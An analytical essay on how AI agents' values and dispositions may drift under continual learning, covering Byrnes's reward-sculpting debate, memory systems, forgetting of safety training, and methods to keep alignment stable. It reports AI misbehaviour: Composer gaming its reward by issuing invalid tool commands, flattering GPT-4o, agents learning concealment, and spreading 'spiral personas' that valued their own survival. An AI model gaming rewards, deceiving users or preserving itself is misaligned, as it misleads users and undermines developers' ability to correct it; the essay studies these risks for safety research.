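Another objection, from a commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, is that Byrnes gives innate instincts too much credit. The commenter argues that people learn much of their morality from culture and then come to feel it strongly. For most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, not even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Concern for all beings everywhere, as in utilitarianism, spread largely through argument and writing. An AI trained on human text might learn the same ideas and apply them to new cases by reasoning. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

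This objection challenges the claim most important to Byrnes's argument, that an AI without human instincts would have nothing to consult in a new situation. Language models do consult something when they reason about unfamiliar dilemmas, even if nobody can say exactly what. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument "kinda wrong". He had already noted in the essay that science-fiction scenarios are not a real test, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. He was concerned with changes as large as the one between ancient Egypt and the present. The commenter doubts that people cope well with changes of that size either, since an ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove of modern morality.

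Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine, which he attributes mainly to their imitation of people, but he doesn't expect this to last. He thinks a future kind of AI will not learn by imitation at all, and that even if imitation remains part of training, RL will increasingly shape the result. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules. He argues that people absorb culture, for instance by copying those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. An AI without such drives could therefore know everything about human morality and remain indifferent to it.

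Another commenter proposed raising an AI as people raise children, by talking to it and teaching it before it becomes too powerful. Byrnes agrees that experience matters as well as the reward function, but he thinks no upbringing could make up for a bad reward function. He cites identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up in the same family or in different families in the same country. The upbringing will also end eventually, and developers cannot control what a continually learning agent learns from the wider world after that.

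### Could character training keep up?

The disagreement matters most if language models become continual learners. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about what it wants. Imitation brings human restraint, but Byrnes does not think it can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He thinks search can, but that it is ruthless by default. A commenter objected that an AI could start by imitating humans and keep human-like goals as RL made it more capable.

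Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitation. People change the connections in their brains as they learn, whereas a language model with frozen weights can learn new things only from the text in its context window. Byrnes predicts that a model whose training data contained no linear algebra could not build on the subject's ideas, even if it were given several textbooks. Each concept depends on others, so the model would have to work through a chain of unfamiliar ideas every time it produced a token. A person with the same books would make progress over weeks or months, because each idea would become familiar before they moved on to the next.

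Critics replied that a model can write notes for itself, so it need not understand everything in one step. RL might also teach it to write explanations suited to how it processes text. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text, which the model would understand no better than the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment. One critic added that automating AI research may not require such deep new learning.

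Developers could instead update the weights regularly, using what the model has learned in its recent work. Byrnes leaves open whether this would succeed, but points out that the learning would then come from the program that selects the data and updates the weights, not from imitation. That program needs some way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, or errors will accumulate. He argues that any such test acts as an objective, and that after enough updates it will outweigh the niceness the model learned from human text.

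One answer is to continue character training throughout continual learning. Some updates would then always reinforce the intended character, and the model could check its conduct against its existing values, as people do when they notice that a goal has led them astray. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's argument thought this approach was more likely than not to produce AIs that stay nice, but was somewhat less confident about superintelligence.

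Byrnes objects that character training itself depends on human text. A model that trains on the sentence "I will be honest" becomes more honest because people who write this usually go on to tell the truth. If everyone who wrote it had then lied, the same training would teach the model to lie. There is less reason to expect character training to work as the weights move further from their pretrained state.

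Developers could have a frozen copy of an earlier model judge the new one, but Byrnes argues that strong training would teach the new model to exploit the judge's mistakes, and weak training might not keep up with the changes that continual learning causes.

The reporting example suggests that the quality of the judge matters more than the amount of continued character training. Suppose that a small share of the agent's misleading reports go to a judge who always recognises them and gives −10, while the rest earn 9 on average as before. If the judge sees more than about 5.3% of them, their average reward stays below 8 and honest reports still earn more. A modest amount of continued character training could therefore be enough to keep the agent honest. But if the judge notices only one misleading report in 20, as the agent's employers do, the average remains 9 however many reports the judge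 sees.

### Which risk to accept

A commenter on the original essay pointed out that an agent can be over-sculpted and under-sculpted at once, although the terms suggest that there is a right amount in between. The agent might have learned to exploit one part of its reward while its idea of flourishing was already failing in new situations.

By mid-2026, Byrnes was describing the choice as a dilemma. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he kept going back and forth, rejecting one approach because of one danger and then the other because of the opposite danger. A similar dilemma applies to values. Locking in the belief that torture is bad also rules out some moral progress and may create something brittle, but if developers lock in nothing, they cannot predict what the AI will eventually want.

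He tentatively suggests that an agent should mostly keep updating its desires. People already live this way, and their values change without anyone having fixed them in advance. He hopes that a capable agent would use its foresight to protect the values it cares about most. The agent's tendency to preserve its goals would then be part of the solution, but this tendency helps only if those goals are good by the time the agent can defend them.

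Byrnes would also like to postpone the most difficult changes. He would prefer to use a brain-like AI first as an adviser that enjoys understanding things and takes pride in telling people the truth, even when they don't want to hear it. It would have read-only access to books and websites, and would talk to people about how to deal with more dangerous AI instead of acting on its own. He expects this plan to fail but likes the alternatives less. Keeping the adviser away from new technology would delay some of the situations that strain its concepts, though he notes that it could still transform those concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

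## How language model agents can change after release

Byrnes's hypothetical agent would adjust its desires with every reward. The language model agents on sale in late 2026 change less directly, because their weights stay fixed during use and most of what they learn after release is stored as text. At least one company has also retrained models on its users' activity and replaced the old versions within hours. Models whose weights change during use are still a research subject.

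### What agents learn after release

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes. The first version, released in April 2024, saved a fact only when a user told it to, according to The Decoder. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", which automatically goes through past conversations, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around dreaming. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

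Anthropic offers developers a process called "dreaming" for agents that run on Claude. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the old one intact. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the process looks for patterns across several agents, and that developers can review each change or let the software apply it automatically.

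Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what it will need. A Chinese news report on that article, Yang's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), describes tests in which models played *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, had 413 memory files after 10,000 steps and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges. The models also differ in general ability, so memory cannot explain the whole gap.

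A wrong memory can cause repeated failures. In one run, Claude recorded the wrong position for a building and kept failing in the same way until dreaming compared the note with the original log and corrected it. Yang also reports that loading too much memory at the start of a session makes the model worse at following instructions. The amount of memory loaded can therefore affect an agent's obedience even if none of the memories concern obedience.

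An agent can also rewrite its instructions. Researchers call everything around the model its harness, which includes the system prompt, memory, files describing skills, and the program that runs the model. Coding agents such as Claude Code load a file of project notes, CLAUDE.md, in each session. Some experimental agents rewrite their own prompt or program after a batch of tasks.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained models on what its users do. For its autocomplete model, Tab, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar process for its coding agent, Composer. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, reinforcement learning (RL) updates all the weights, and Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. One cycle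 takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer's weights stay fixed between releases. Titans, a Google design that Knoche describes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), instead has a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever an input is surprising. The largest version had only 760 million weights. Cost is also an obstacle to giving each user different weights, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once.

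In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly, without any training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in five of eight sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

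### Forgetting old tasks

Providers have good reason to keep weights frozen. Training a network on a new task can abruptly destroy its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because both tasks use the same weights, and the loss for the new task does not measure errors on the old one.

Suppose a model has finished learning task A, so that very small changes to its weights barely affect the loss $L_A$. If training on task B then moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on A becomes approximately

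$$L_A(w + \Delta) \approx L_A(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply $L_A$ curves in each direction. Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction raises the loss four times as much, while moving them in a direction that does not matter for A leaves the loss unchanged. Forgetting therefore depends on how far training moves the weights and on whether the two tasks rely on the same weights.

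A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. In one common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes a unit's incoming weights so that this happens on every example, the gradient for those weights is also zero, and the unit stops learning. A network that trains on many tasks in succession may accumulate such units. Lost plasticity would make it harder for a developer to correct a bad disposition.

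A model can forget its safety training when it is trained on new tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites the TRACE benchmark, on which training aligned models on a series of new tasks weakened both their safety and their general ability. The new tasks need not be harmful. For example, a set of accounting problems contains no requests for help with weapons, so whether a model still refuses such requests has no effect on its loss. Nothing in the training preserves the refusals, and elasticity, if it exists, would also pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

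It is unclear how serious this is, since ordinary training made Huang and colleagues' models less safe but hardly changed the models of Tice and colleagues. Hou and colleagues also cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task. If refusals work the same way, a little more training might restore them, but someone would first have to notice that the model had stopped refusing.

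Computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In a machine-learning conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan similarly warns that many alignment techniques assume a single model that does not change.

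### Learning from the model's own answers

Hou and colleagues report that RL and other training on a model's own outputs cause notably less forgetting than training it to imitate answers from other sources, which tends to move the model further from its original behaviour.

For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 20% of the time, the second 5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. By the formula for the RL optimum, two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio, so if RL removes all the wrong answers, the model will give the first correct answer 80% of the time and the second 20%. But if every example in an imitation dataset happens to use the second answer, imitation will teach the model to give that one every time.

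Both models now answer perfectly, but they have not moved equally far. Drift can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, as in the RL penalty:

$$D_{\text{RL}} = \log\frac{1}{0.25} \approx 1.39, \qquad D_{\text{imitation}} = \log\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 3.00$$

The RL-trained model is as close to the original as any model that always answers this question correctly can be. Imitation would do equally well if the examples were the original model's own correct answers, in the proportions it already produced them.

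A small drift on the new task does not guarantee that old abilities survive, since the divergence says nothing about which weights changed.

### Text updates against weight updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, compared eight ways of updating a model, mostly using Qwen3-8B. Two change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains a "playbook" of advice. Four change all the weights, including GRPO, a form of RL, and SDFT, which uses the model's previous version as a teacher to limit how much the new one changes. The other two compress text into a small add-on or make a temporary update for each input, and the model learned little from them in most of the tests.

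In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), models learned three unrelated tasks in turn, with 500 examples each: using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The methods ranked differently when the models had to learn facts that Wikipedia had revised between November 2025 and February 2026 while retaining unchanged ones. GEPA learned the revised facts best, though its F1 score reached only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell much further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only weight-changing method whose scores on revised and unchanged facts did not move in opposite directions.

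In another test, the models read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. They trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because share prices made the reward very noisy. ACE improved on past years but failed on future ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from near 50% to about 62%. The average covers fewer years as training goes on, so some of that rise may reflect which years were left.

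These results qualify the claim that RL causes less forgetting, because RL's advantage depends on what changes in the world and how reliable the reward is. According to the study, prompts alone are insufficient in most of its settings. But in its most realistic setting, chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, the text playbook helped at every chain length. On three-step chains it raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0% on the same chains, but that model learned from a stronger agent's records instead of its own experience.

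Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.6 Flash is a more capable model, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, used it to study text updates in more detail. The agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks, such as querying a database or running simulated science experiments, and nobody told it when the kind of task changed. For each kind of task $k$, the researchers measured what the agent learned ($P_k$) and later forgot ($F_k$):

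$$P_k = A[\tau_k, k] - B_k, \qquad F_k = \max\big(0,\; A[\tau_k, k] - A[T, k]\big)$$

Here $B_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ before any learning, $A[\tau_k,k]$ is the accuracy at the end of that task's block, and $A[T,k]$ is the accuracy at the end of the sequence. They also measured interference, which is how far accuracy on a task had fallen below $B_k$ by the time its block began. The table gives averages over four sequences, in percentage points.

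| Method | What it changes | Gain during a task's own block | Loss from interference and forgetting | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Stored memories, retrieved by similarity | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | A section of the system prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory and skill files, and program | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA produced both the largest gains and the most forgetting, because every rule it wrote applied to every later task. In one sequence, it condensed seven sections about databases into one, cutting them from 3,386 characters to 1,034 to make room for other work. By the end of the sequence, a four-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared. Text updates can therefore cause forgetting even when the model's weights don't change.

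All these scores measure competence, not values. The same is true of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gave frozen models 120 professional tasks of five levels each. Claude Code running on Opus 5 did best, clearing 47.7% of the levels. An agent could become less honest and still score well in any of these studies.

### A habit that later work reversed

One result from Chen, Huang and colleagues concerns whether an agent checks with the user or guesses, which is closer to a disposition. Some requests in their tests lacked a necessary detail, and the agent could succeed only by asking for it. Before training, it asked in about 4% to 6% of cases. After a block of such tasks under GEPA, it asked in 29.8%.

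The next block used the same tools and similar wording, but the requests were complete and the scoring penalised needless questions. GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would act without asking. When the researchers tested the agent on incomplete requests again, it asked in only 11.2% of cases. Under Meta-Harness, in a longer sequence, the rate of asking fell from 60.8% to 8.5% after one edit replaced a rule against guessing with an instruction to run tools immediately.

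Even unrelated training affected how the agent handled incomplete requests. Before it had seen any, training on databases had added instructions to look things up, which made it search for missing details instead of asking the user. Under GEPA, accuracy on incomplete requests fell by up to 6.8 points.

ReasoningBank retrieves the single most similar memory for each task instead of using a shared prompt. But the complete and incomplete requests were worded so similarly that, by the end, 52% of the incomplete ones retrieved a memory from the wrong block. A better similarity score would not have solved this, because the two kinds of request differed in what the agent should do, not in their subject.

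The experiment used simulated users and tools, and the agent was learning what its score rewarded. Still, a developer who tested the agent after the first block would have found it much more willing to ask than it was 50 tasks later. If the same prompt contained a rule against deleting files without permission, a later edit could remove it just as easily.

### Learning from tasks that nobody chose for safety

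The forum essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) considers how an agent's values could change after release. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct and add tasks that reinforce good conduct. An agent that keeps learning after release learns from whatever work it does, so its dispositions may move towards those that earn high scores in that work. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour becoming less honest about their time, or salespeople becoming better at manipulation.

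Jackson and colleagues observed a case in Composer, a deployed system. They at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. Users would have seen an agent that asked before acting, as a cautious agent would, although the behaviour came from a flaw in the reward.

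Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated training, because people who want working code will notice. Each attempt then shows developers a problem to fix. Relying on users works for faults that they can see and dislike. It would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which many users rated highly, and it would not catch a security flaw until someone discovered it, which could take a year.

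The users may also want something dishonest. The essay cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues (not the OpenAI group) that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The experiment shows how easily a job can reward concealment. Emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect that such an agent would become less honest in other work, but this is conjecture. The essay also suggests that tasks lasting weeks would push agents towards pursuing outcomes by whatever means work, which is conjecture too.

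Learning after release could also undo a developer's choices about pretraining data. Tice and colleagues saw a use for filtering out text on how to evade oversight, but an agent might come across the same text while working and retain it. According to the essay, a malicious user could supply harmful material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

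### Simplifying values through reflection

An agent's values might also change because it thinks about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses "value systematisation" to mean an agent coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is utilitarianism. People who begin with ordinary moral intuitions about promises, kindness and fairness may conclude that these all matter because they increase welfare, and then care mainly about welfare.

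Suppose an assistant values both honesty and kindness, and a user asks for an opinion on a poem written for a funeral. After thinking about the conflict, the assistant saves a note that honesty matters because it usually helps people. As with the rival motives in the barn-painting example, the old values and the simpler one in the note lead to the same behaviour in most later conversations, because honesty does help. The behaviour differs when a lie would help more, because by then the assistant has lost its separate reason for being honest.

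*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several reasons to expect such reflection. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness often conflict. An agent may also face situations where people have no settled preferences for it to follow. Developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

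A change in how an agent understands the world could have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people. A language model that valued conscious welfare might similarly come to believe that consciousness does not exist. It could then keep valuing the everyday idea of welfare, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters. Byrnes raised a similar uncertainty when he asked what would happen to an AI's idea of flourishing.

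These are conjectures based on human examples, and the essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers could train it not to question its instructions. The essay replies that planning sometimes involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so the agent will have learned to question goals. That is convincing for minor steps in a plan, but it is less clear, as the essay concedes, that the agent would also question its deepest values.

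Lasting memory makes the question more pressing because an agent can save what it concludes about its values and start the next session from there. Until recently, those conclusions disappeared when the conversation ended. Some of the resulting changes may be improvements, such as extending moral concern to animals. Others could be terrible. The essay's example is an extreme version of the view that only suffering matters, which could justify killing everyone to end suffering.

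### Spreading values between copies

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and what one copy learns could reach the others. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes an observed case of indirect spread, in which a persona could reach another copy only through people who chose to pass it on. Some chatbots took on what Lopez calls "spiral personas" and persuaded users to bring up the same persona in many chats. Users also shared prompts that would recreate it and posted descriptions of it online.

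Shared memory would remove that step. Several Claude Code agents working on one task can already use the same CLAUDE.md file, and dreaming can combine lessons from several agents. Both are observed channels for spreading information, but it is still conjecture that values will spread through them.

When copies of an agent share a memory, a bad note saved by one copy can affect them all. Suppose an agent has a one-in-100,000 chance in each session of saving a note that leads to bad behaviour, and each of 1,000 copies runs ten sessions a day. With separate memories, each copy has about a 0.3% chance of saving such a note within 30 days. With a shared memory that nobody checks, there is about a 95% chance that at least one copy will save a bad note in that time, and all 1,000 could then read it. A correction could spread just as quickly. These figures are invented and assume that the sessions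 are independent, but the effect of sharing does not depend on the exact numbers.

Some values might also spread more readily than others. Alex Mallen argues that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values to future copies, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task does not. Values that favor long-term influence would therefore become more common over time, and Mallen considers most of them dangerous. Consistent with this argument, the personas that tried to spread in the documented cases also valued their own survival. But those cases attracted attention because the personas spread, so they provide little evidence of how often such values arise.

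Reviewing the agents' shared notes may not be enough to stop a fault from spreading. Subliminal learning, as in the owl experiment, works best between models with the same origin, and copies of one agent share an origin. If a company trained some copies on text written by others, the trained copies could acquire a fault that no reviewer would find in the text. Notes that the agents read but were not trained on would not pass on a fault in this way.

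A different weakness of text is that anyone can copy it. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, another agent can take on its personality by loading them, without stealing any weights. In an essay, a writer known as Egg Syntax describes how agents might reproduce by copying such files and starting new agents with them, but considers this less worrying than spread through shared memories that people cannot read.

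The three kinds of change could also reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and save the principle where other copies will read it. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies are somewhat unlikely to sell agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can interpret, and may instead keep such agents for their own hardest research and release tested snapshots. That could change if open-source developers release such agents and they prove much more capable.

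## Keeping dispositions stable while a system learns

Developers of today's assistants can leave alignment training and safety tests until just before release. If practice at coding has made a model more willing to cheat, later training can correct this, and the tests cover the same weights that users will get. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. Developers lose it when an agent learns on the job, because the agent's work acts as further training after alignment training and testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's refusals and skills depend on the same weights, so this further training can weaken what earlier training instilled.

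Testing also becomes harder. Software can automatically test a frozen model in thousands of scenarios, but the behaviour of an agent with months of memories depends on those memories. Testers could write an artificial memory store of the same size, though Alex Mallen doubts they could easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one. For example, an agent might have tried something in March, heard a client complain in April and changed its habits in May.

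### Holding on to earlier preferences

One remedy is to penalise a model for losing what it learned in earlier alignment training. A survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, sums up methods of this kind in a single loss:

$$L = L_{\text{now}}(w) + \lambda R(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}) - \gamma M_{\text{old}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model, with weights $w$, fits the preferences the developer is now training on. The retention term $R$ grows as the model $\pi$ moves away from earlier aligned versions $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The optional term $M_{\text{old}}$ represents the use of stored records of past preferences, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the last two terms. A method called COPR adds a retention term to direct preference optimisation, CPPO adds one to reinforcement learning (RL), and LifeAlign also uses stored preferences.

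The choice of earlier version matters a lot. Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting files 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Users find the questions tiresome, and in every round of retraining they rate deleting without asking one point higher. If $R$ is the usual distance penalty from RL and $\lambda = 1$, the optimal odds of asking in each round are the reference version's odds divided by $e$ (about 2.72). After one round the agent asks 87% of the time.

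If each round uses the previous version as its reference, the odds that the agent asks shrink by the same factor every time. It asks 49% of the time after three rounds and 11% after five. If every round instead uses the version the developer tested, the agent keeps asking 87% of the time, however many rounds follow. A larger $\lambda$ would make the steps smaller in both cases, but they would still add up with a moving reference.

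A retention term preserves bad preferences as well as good ones. If OpenAI had retrained the flattering version of GPT-4o with a strong retention term instead of withdrawing it, the term would have preserved the flattery. Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where good behaviour decays, from conflict, where old and new preferences are incompatible. They find that most methods address only forgetting. In a conflict, someone has to decide how much weight recent preferences deserve, whether safety rules outrank them, and whether the answers should differ between cultures or professions.

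The survey suggests storing safety rules in frozen layers of the network and training helpfulness in small add-ons. Freezing the layers would keep their weights from changing, but an add-on can still change what the whole network does, so the developer would have to test the network with the add-ons in place.

### Choosing which examples to train on

A developer can also leave the loss alone and filter the training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, published by Thong Bach and colleagues in April 2026, gives a method for this that needs no examples of safe behaviour. It uses the size of the gradient that each example $(x_i, y_i)$ produces:

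$$G_i = \lVert \nabla L(x_i, y_i) \rVert$$

An example with a large $G_i$ would change the weights a lot, usually because the aligned model would have answered very differently. For each batch, the method first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, which removes about a third of them. It then calculates $G_i$ for the rest and trains on the examples whose $G_i$ is closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

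The researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they gave the models 520 harmful requests and had a classifier count the unsafe answers. The table shows averages over the stages and three runs. The last two columns show by how many percentage points the medical stage raised the score on medical questions.

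| Model | Unsafe answers, all data | Unsafe answers, random examples | Unsafe answers, selected examples | Average task score, all data | Average task score, selected examples | Medical gain, all data | Medical gain, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1% | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5% | 46.4% | 1.1 | −0.8 |
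| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% | 58.1% | 3.9 | 0.4 |

Selection cut unsafe answers by more than half on every model. Random selection helped much less, so not all of the benefit comes from training on less data. But Qwen2.5-7B had given unsafe answers to only 2.1% of requests before this training, so selection slowed the loss of safety without preventing it. The results also varied widely between stages and depended on the order of the tasks. In two other orders, Llama gave unsafe answers to about 1% of requests when trained on selected examples.

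The average task scores combine new learning with the retention of old skills. In the medical stage, the models trained on selected examples gained half as much as usual or almost nothing, but their averages stayed close to those from ordinary training because they forgot less. At the end, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.8% of the mathematics problems after selective training, against 40.4% after ordinary training. A company that retrains a system mainly to teach it something new might not want to give up new learning for better retention. Selective training also took about 1.5 times as long.

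The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless. Many were classification tasks or short factual questions, and the answers in this group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. The aligned models tend to give long answers, so training them on a short one produces a large gradient. Rao and colleagues found that differences in answer length explained much of an apparent recovery from misalignment, and length may also explain part of this effect. Repeating the experiment with answers of equal length would help test this.

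The filter would probably miss bad conduct written in the assistant's usual style. For example, a flattering review of a weak story is long, fluent and close to what the model might have written itself, so its gradient could easily fall near the median.

Simple retention terms did poorly in the same experiments. With a penalty for moving away from the aligned model, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers was still 33.5%, and Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than it did without the penalty. Such penalties usually compare the new model with the aligned one only on the training prompts, in which case they have little effect on how the new model answers harmful requests. They would probably work better if they compared the models on prompts where the disposition matters.

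O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small add-on to the weights and discourages overlap between these add-ons, came closer to the selection method. Its rates of unsafe answers were 16.5%, 23.3% and 6.8%, and it took only 3% longer than ordinary training. Its average task score was lower on Qwen2.5-7B and higher on the other two models.

### Repeating character training

A developer could keep restoring the model's old character instead of protecting it from change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving an agent a small amount of character training every day before putting it back to work. The essay cites a similar protocol from Jackson and colleagues, who retrain Cursor's coding agent every five hours. Daily training is therefore practical, although their rewards come from users' reactions to code instead of a description of character. Cost need not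 be an obstacle either, since automated researchers can already find training methods for well-measured faults cheaply.

Suppose the agent is meant to admit its mistakes 95% of the time, and each day's work lowers the rate by two points. If each evening's character training closes half of the gap to 95%, the rate after training settles at 93%. If it closes only a tenth of the gap, the rate settles at 77%. But suppose the decline happens only in long technical jobs, and the training uses short conversations that don't change the agent's behavior in those jobs. After 25 days, the rate in those jobs is down to 45%, while a test made of short conversations still gives a good score.

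The developer therefore has to detect where the agent has changed, which ordinary tests may not show. In Evans's experiments, misalignment that ordinary tests missed often returned when a prompt resembled the original bad data. For a working agent, such prompts would resemble its recent jobs, so the tests should draw on those jobs. They also need to check the agent's actions instead of its wording, since Sadasivan's models learned the phrases of a careful assistant without becoming more careful.

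Even successful correction may not fully remove a disposition. Huang and colleagues' models relearned a disposition faster when they had earlier been trained in it for longer, so an agent that repeatedly picks up a bad habit at work and has it corrected each evening might pick it up more quickly each time. Nobody seems to have tested this over many cycles. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for advances that would make an assistant's character much harder to override, even through direct fine-tuning. Such a character would need repair less often, but would also be harder to correct if the developer had got it wrong.

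An advantage of frequent retraining is that when an agent behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, the developer could train it on that situation within a day. This might work better than adding another sentence to the system prompt.

### Bounded and readable updates

A bounded update keeps a system within a set distance of the version the developer tested. A readable update is one a person can inspect, such as a note in plain language. Both properties are matters of degree, and an update can have one without the other.

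| Kind of update | What the developer can inspect | What she can undo | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded and readable, such as a short file of notes with strict limits on what it can change | Every note | Any note, or all of them | Notes whose effect is not obvious from their wording |
| Unbounded but readable, such as a growing memory store | Every note, though perhaps only with the help of other models | Any note, but not easily the later ones that built on it | Harmful combinations of harmless notes |
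| Bounded but unreadable, such as a small weight add-on with a distance limit | Test results and the measured distance | The whole add-on | Changes on prompts where she did not measure the distance |
| Unbounded and unreadable, such as free updates to all the weights | Test results for one version | Everything since the last saved copy, including useful learning | Changes since the last test and on untested prompts |

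Text is easy to inspect, but it can still have large effects. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' experiments, an agent largely stopped asking for missing details after a single edit to its instructions. A developer could read and reverse that edit, but limiting the length of the instructions would not have prevented it.

If an agent's memory is readable, a filter can check what the agent has retained as well as what it has seen. If the agent learns by changing its weights, the main protection is a saved copy of the earlier version. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends that companies keep the old version whenever they retrain a whole model, and test the new one on every kind of task against a frozen baseline, because a change in behaviour can spread to all of them. According to the taxonomy, large deployments that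 keep learning almost always update only part of the model, to limit forgetting.

A bound on behaviour gives a guarantee that can be calculated. Let $p$ be the probability that the tested version does something in a given situation, and $q$ the probability after learning. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' behaviour must stay below $\varepsilon$, then

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \varepsilon$$

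Suppose the tested agent deletes files without permission 1% of the time, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Learning can raise that rate to at most about 3.6%. But the same limit applies to useful behaviour. If the agent solves a certain kind of problem with a method it finds only 5% of the time, learning can raise that rate to at most about 10%. For the agent to learn to use the method every time, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 3, which would also allow it to learn to delete files without permission most of the time.

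A developer could set a tight bound on divergence for work with files and a loose one for problem-solving, but only if she could tell in advance which bound each situation needed. She would also have to estimate the divergence from a sample of situations.

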